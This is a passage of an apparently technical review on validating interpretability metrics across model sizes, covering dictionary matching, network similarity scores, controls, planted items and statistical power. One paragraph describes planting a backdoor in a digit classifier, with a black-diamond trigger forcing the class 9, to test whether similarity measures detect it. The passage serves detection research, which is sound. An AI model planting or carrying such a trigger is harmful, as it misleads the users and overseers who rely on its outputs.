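### Similarity scores between networks

Claims that two models share a structure usually rest on a similarity score, which also needs validation. For sparse autoencoders, researchers often match the latents of two dictionaries by the cosine similarity of their directions. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) tested whether matching dictionaries are interchangeable. It used copies of a 104,000-parameter toy transformer that tracks nested brackets, and nine training runs of Pythia-70m. Within each set, the models differed only in their random seed.

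In the middle layers, at least 98% of the directions had a match with a cosine similarity above 0.5. But when McCann used one model's dictionary to reconstruct another's activations, the result was worse than always predicting the average activation. The encoder, which computes how strongly each latent fires, did not work on the other model. A single rotation of the activations, fitted on one batch of data, mostly fixed this, raising explained variance to about 0.98 in the toy model and to between 0.85 and 0.99 in Pythia.

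These results are hard to reconcile. McCann found that the fitted rotations look random, but a random rotation should destroy the match between directions. With about 4,000 latents in 512 dimensions, the best match for a random direction typically has a cosine similarity below 0.2, whereas the reported average was above 0.9. One possible explanation is that the dictionaries started from the same random directions and training barely moved them. Korznikov and colleagues saw directions stay close to their starting points early in training. If that happened here, the match would not be evidence of shared features. Researchers could check this by training dictionaries from different starting points.

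In the toy model, the dictionaries also explained 94% to 98% of the variance in random noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations. The repaired score is hardly higher than that, so the successful repair is weaker evidence than the failed transfer. The failed transfer shows that matching directions do not guarantee a working dictionary.

Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, compare the functions that networks compute. Their method works for multilinear networks, which multiply signals together where ordinary networks use functions such as ReLU. The whole network is then a polynomial, and its coefficients form a tensor, a many-dimensional array of numbers. For two networks with tensors $A$ and $B$, the similarity is

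$$\mathrm{sim}(A,B) = \frac{\langle A, B\rangle_M}{\|A\|_M\,\|B\|_M}$$

where $M$ weights the coefficients so that the result reflects agreement over all normally distributed inputs. The similarity equals 1 only if the networks compute the same function, up to a positive factor.

They tested it on a network that reads house numbers. During training they added a backdoor meant to make the network classify any image with a small black diamond as a 9. The backdoor worked 96% of the time, while accuracy on ordinary test images stayed at 81%. The table shows how sharply each measure separated versions of the network from before and after the change, calculated as the average similarity within each period minus the average similarity between periods.

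| Measure | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on ordinary images | 0.09 |
| Cosine similarity of the weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, output for "9" only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

Comparing outputs works best, but only if the evaluator already knows the trigger. Tensor similarity does not require knowing the trigger, because it covers inputs missing from the test images. However, it does not apply to ordinary transformers, and the largest network Gonzalez and colleagues tested was a two-layer transformer.

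Sun and Toneva designed a score for whether two ordinary transformers share an algorithm. They make variants of models A and B by altering components outside the relevant circuit, which should leave the algorithm unchanged. Then they check whether A's internal representations are closer to those of its own variant or to B's. If the two models share an algorithm, B's should be closer about half the time, which gives a score of 1. If each model is always closer to its own variant, the score is 0.

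To calibrate the score, Sun and Toneva wrote six algorithms that check whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10, and built 100 models of each. The four algorithms that sort the numbers averaged 0.43 with one another and 0.01 with the two that count them. On the IOI task, scores averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two families, as the earlier circuit analyses would suggest. The largest model had about 2.9 billion parameters. Two pairs of models from different families scored higher than expected, for unknown reasons.

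Researchers can also test a metric directly by changing a network in ways that leave its function intact. In McCann's toy transformer, for example, they can rotate the whole residual stream and adjust the weights to match, and the outputs stay the same. If the construct depends only on what the model computes, both versions have the same true level of it and should get the same score. This test needs no ground truth and works at any model size. It would expose a metric that depends on arbitrary coordinates, but it can't show whether the intercept or loading differs between small and large models.

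### Toy models varied on purpose

One way to estimate how much a calibration might change is to measure how much it already varies among toy models. Researchers would vary one suspected cause at a time, such as the number of features or the training method, and estimate the intercept and loading in each toy model. With $K$ toy models whose intercepts have mean $\bar\nu$ and standard deviation $s$, the 95% range for the intercept of a new model is

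$$\bar\nu \pm t\,s\sqrt{1+\tfrac{1}{K}}$$

where $t$ comes from Student's distribution with $K-1$ degrees of freedom. Take a loading of 0.6 in every model, and intercepts with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Five toy models give a range of −0.10 to 0.50 for the next intercept, so a score of 0.5 could mean any level from 0 to 1. With twenty toy models, the possible levels run from 0.14 to 0.86. Adding more hardly helps, because the variation between models remains.

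Testing the metric across varied toy models would have exposed the problem with explained variance, which accompanied good recovery in some toy models and poor recovery in others. But the range of results across toy models applies to the large model only if that model resembles another draw from the same population. For instance, if no toy model can recognise that it is being tested, varying the toy models will not show how recognition affects the score.

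### Controls at both ends

Null controls in the large model estimate the metric's intercept there. An *oracle control*, a system known to have a high level of the construct, supplies a second point, and the difference between the two gives the loading. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* uses hard-coded circuits as oracle controls. It tests whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to the circuit, and whether every part of the circuit is needed. The hard-coded circuits met these criteria, while circuits discovered in trained transformers met them to varying degrees.

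Either control can reveal a bad metric. Chanin's hand-built perfect dictionary was an oracle control that exposed the weakness of spurious correlation removal (SCR). Mechanistic Validity cites a 2025 null control by Sutter and colleagues for interchange intervention accuracy. This score measures how well a proposed variable matches a model's activations by swapping those activations between inputs and checking whether the output changes as predicted. If the mapping between variable and activations can be any nonlinear function, the score is nearly perfect even on randomly initialised models.

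Testing every model size against its own untrained version is simple, and Mechanistic Validity recommends comparing models by how far they score above that baseline. This corrects for differences in the intercept but not in the loading. If the loading is 0.6 in toy models and 0.2 in large ones, a toy model and a large model that both fully have the construct will still score 0.6 and 0.2 above their baselines.

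An oracle control could correct the loading, but for many constructs nobody can build one in a large model, because that requires knowing the model's true features or circuit. Controls at only the bottom and top of the scale also can't show whether the relation between score and construct is curved. For example, if the score equals the construct in toy models and its square in large ones, the controls score 0 and 1 in both, but a construct level of 0.5 scores 0.5 in toy models and 0.25 in large ones.

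### Damage in known doses

Researchers who can't build a perfect tool for a large model can still make an existing one worse. They might replace a quarter of a dictionary's latents with random ones, then half, then all of them, and do the same in a toy model. If the dictionary starts at a recovery level of $c$ and random latents recover nothing, the expected score after replacing a share $p$ is

$$x = \nu + \lambda\,c\,(1-p)$$

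When everything has been replaced, only the intercept remains. The slope is $-\lambda c$, so it depends on both the loading $\lambda$ and the unknown starting level $c$. With a loading of 0.6 and a starting level of 0.8, full replacement lowers the score by 0.48 in the toy model. If it lowers the score by only 0.24 in the large model, the loading may have halved, or the dictionary may have been half as good to begin with. Equal slopes are therefore weak evidence of equal loadings.

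A score that stays flat after damage is easier to interpret when the researcher knows that the damage matters. For example, the autointerp and sparse probing scores stayed flat when Chanin shuffled a dictionary's directions.

The same dose may also degrade two models by different amounts. When Geng and colleagues replaced the same share of a circuit's edges, agreement with the full model fell much further in most InterpBench models than on the IOI task in GPT-2 small. Comparing slopes makes sense only if the construct itself falls equally in both models.

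### The same item planted in small and large models

Researchers can plant a known fact, trait or circuit in both a small and a large model, which gives them an anchor that ordinary test data lack. They train both models until an independent test shows that the item is equally strong in each, then measure how much the metric's score rises. Part of the rise may come from traces of narrow training, so they can also train control models on similar text without the item and subtract the rise seen there. If the remaining rise is smaller in the large model, the metric has a lower loading on that item in that model. The scores of the untreated models, which lack the item, are the intercepts.

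Zaman and Srivastava's study with planted facts comes close to this design, although it mainly compared two models of similar size. They found a faithfulness metric that worked well in one model and did worse than chance in the other.

The main difficulty is making the planted item equally strong in the small and large models. A large model might show a trait as often as a small one, but the trait might be less firmly established, or the model might have more ways to produce it. Szablewski and colleagues found that auditing scores depend on the planting method, so researchers would also need several methods at each model size. Even if the metric works equally well on planted items in both models, it may work differently on what they learned in ordinary training.

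### Several constructs and several methods

In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed the *multitrait-multimethod matrix*, a table of correlations for several constructs, each measured in several ways. For instance, psychologists might measure depression and anxiety with both a questionnaire and an interview. The two measures of depression should correlate most strongly. The depression and anxiety questionnaires should correlate less, and the depression questionnaire and the anxiety interview least of all. If the two questionnaires correlate more strongly than the two measures of depression, the scores depend more on the method than on the construct.

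Mechanistic Validity applies this to circuits. The circuits that two discovery methods find for indirect object identification (IOI) should be more alike than the circuits that one method finds for IOI and for another task. The comparison guards against artefacts such as the one Sheng and Fu found, where circuits appeared to agree because of how the software broke ties.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to 56 benchmarks and 53 models, including open models with 0.5 to 685 billion parameters. They regressed the correlation between each pair of benchmarks on whether the two share a concept, such as reasoning or refusal, and whether they share a score format. Sharing a format had about twice the effect of sharing a concept (0.275 against 0.138). When they reduced format to two categories, benchmarks scored by a language model and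 all others, the effect of format rose to 0.526 and the effect of concept disappeared.

Some benchmarks also seem to measure the wrong concept. BBQ, a widely reported test of bias, asks questions such as which of two people is strong when the text does not say. A wrong answer may reflect a stereotype or poor reasoning. Model rankings by BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with those on other bias benchmarks.

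Researchers could detect a change of meaning by computing the correlation matrix separately for small and large models. If BBQ accuracy correlated with bias in one group and with reasoning in the other, its meaning would have changed. Desai and colleagues split their models by release date instead, and their findings held both before and after October 2024. A split by size would still miss a shift that affects all models in a group equally, because adding a constant to every score leaves correlations unchanged. Correlations also stay the same if every loading and the noise shrink in proportion.

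The matrix needs many models and distinct methods. Contreras calculated one for 25 models, but compared one self-report questionnaire with another, so the shared method could account for the correlations. With only 25 models, a correlation of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.13 to 0.75, which is too wide to rank most of the correlations.

### Predictions made before the next model is tested

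Researchers can always find an explanation for a surprising score after they have seen it. *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* (Bugaud) therefore proposes that they register a prediction before the test data exist, test it blind on models they have not yet used, and then intervene on the mechanism at several strengths, with controls.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) shows how scores can be extrapolated to a larger model. The researchers trained Steerling-8B, a language model that passes much of its computation through named concepts, and fitted curves to four interpretability scores from smaller models. One type of curve used only the amount of compute, and the other used the number of parameters and training tokens.

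| Score | Predicted from computing | Predicted from parameters and tokens | Measured at 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in recognising concepts | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Share of the prediction that passes through concepts | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| How well concepts match related words (1 to 5) | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |
| Overlap between named and unnamed concepts | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |

Three scores were close to both predictions. The fourth measured overlap, where lower is better. It was lower than the first curve predicted, which Madsen and colleagues call a favourable surprise, but much higher than the second curve predicted, even though the second curve had fitted the smaller models better ($R^2$ of 0.94 against 0.75). Overlap had also risen sharply late in the large model's training, which had not happened in the small test runs. Because the team extrapolated after training the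 large model, a reader can choose whichever curve supports the conclusion they prefer. Registering one curve in advance would have prevented this.

A forecast of a score can be accurate even if the score's meaning has changed. The score could rise as predicted because the construct grew, or because the intercept rose while the construct stayed the same. Predicting the scores of null controls and planted items in the next model would be a better test, since researchers know what those contain.

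Some studies have used parts of these designs on models with more than 10 billion parameters. Mitsuhashi and colleagues ran null controls for a chain-of-thought score on a 70-billion-parameter model, Zaman and Srivastava planted facts in a 72-billion-parameter model, and the benchmark matrix included even larger ones. None estimated both the intercept and the loading of the same metric in small and large models. McCann lists testing the rotation result above 10 billion parameters as future work.

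### A full design for sparse probing

Sparse probing is a good candidate for a complete study, because Chanin found that it tracks feature recovery in synthetic models. Nobody knows a language model's own features, but researchers could add known ones to its activations:

1. Draw 500 random directions, and decide for every activation which of these features are on and how strongly.
2. Add the features to activations from several language models and several synthetic models, scaled to the same share of the variance.
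3. Train dictionaries of different designs and sparsity on the results, and damage some of them to widen the range of quality.
4. For each dictionary, measure how well it recovers the added features and how accurately sparse probes detect them.
5. Fit a line for each model, with recovery on the horizontal axis and probing accuracy on the vertical axis, and compare the lines.

The researchers also draw a set of features that they never add, as a null control. A probe should do no better than guessing on these. The oracle is a dictionary with the true directions and activations of the added features. The main weakness of this design is that the language model does not use the added features, which may be easier to recover than features it learned. They would be more realistic if some of them depended on the text or on one another.

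The precision of each loading depends on the number of dictionaries $n$, the spread of their recovery $s$, and the scatter $\sigma$ around the line:

$$\mathrm{SE}(\hat\lambda) = \frac{\sigma}{s\sqrt{n-1}}$$

If the loading is 0.6, the scatter is 0.05, and recovery averages 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the correlation between score and recovery is 0.77. This is close to the rank correlation of 0.76 that Chanin found for probes with four latents.

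With five dictionaries, the loading has a standard error of 0.25 and a 95% interval from about −0.2 to 1.4, so the study could not establish that the score rises with recovery. The intercept would be uncertain by ±0.56. If the loading were half as large in a second model, a comparison with five dictionaries per model would detect the difference only about 12% of the time.

An 80% chance of detecting a difference in loadings requires about 46 dictionaries per model. If the loadings are equal, an 80% chance of showing that they differ by less than 0.15 requires about 190. Including damaged dictionaries lowers these numbers to about 13 and 50 if it doubles the spread of recovery.

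That covers only one pair of models. To compare synthetic models with language models in general, researchers need several of each, because loadings also vary between models of the same kind. The following plans are for a standard deviation of 0.1 within each group, with the damaged dictionaries included. If the two groups' average loadings are equal, each plan has just over an 80% chance of showing that they differ by less than 0.15.

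| Dictionaries per model | Models in each group | Dictionaries in total |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 13 | 13 | 338 |
| 5 | 21 | 210 |

Five dictionaries per model can be enough with 42 models, but large language models are scarce, and several sizes from one family are not independent samples. The middle plan is probably the most practical.

A developer with a single new frontier model could use the loadings from the 13 language models to predict the loading in the new one. If the 13 loadings average 0.6, the 95% range for the prediction is 0.32 to 0.88. The developer would publish that range, then add the same features to the frontier model's activations and train 13 dictionaries on them. An estimate outside the range would be evidence that the metric's meaning had changed. But if the true loading had halved to 0.3, the estimate would fall outside the range only slightly more than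 half the time.
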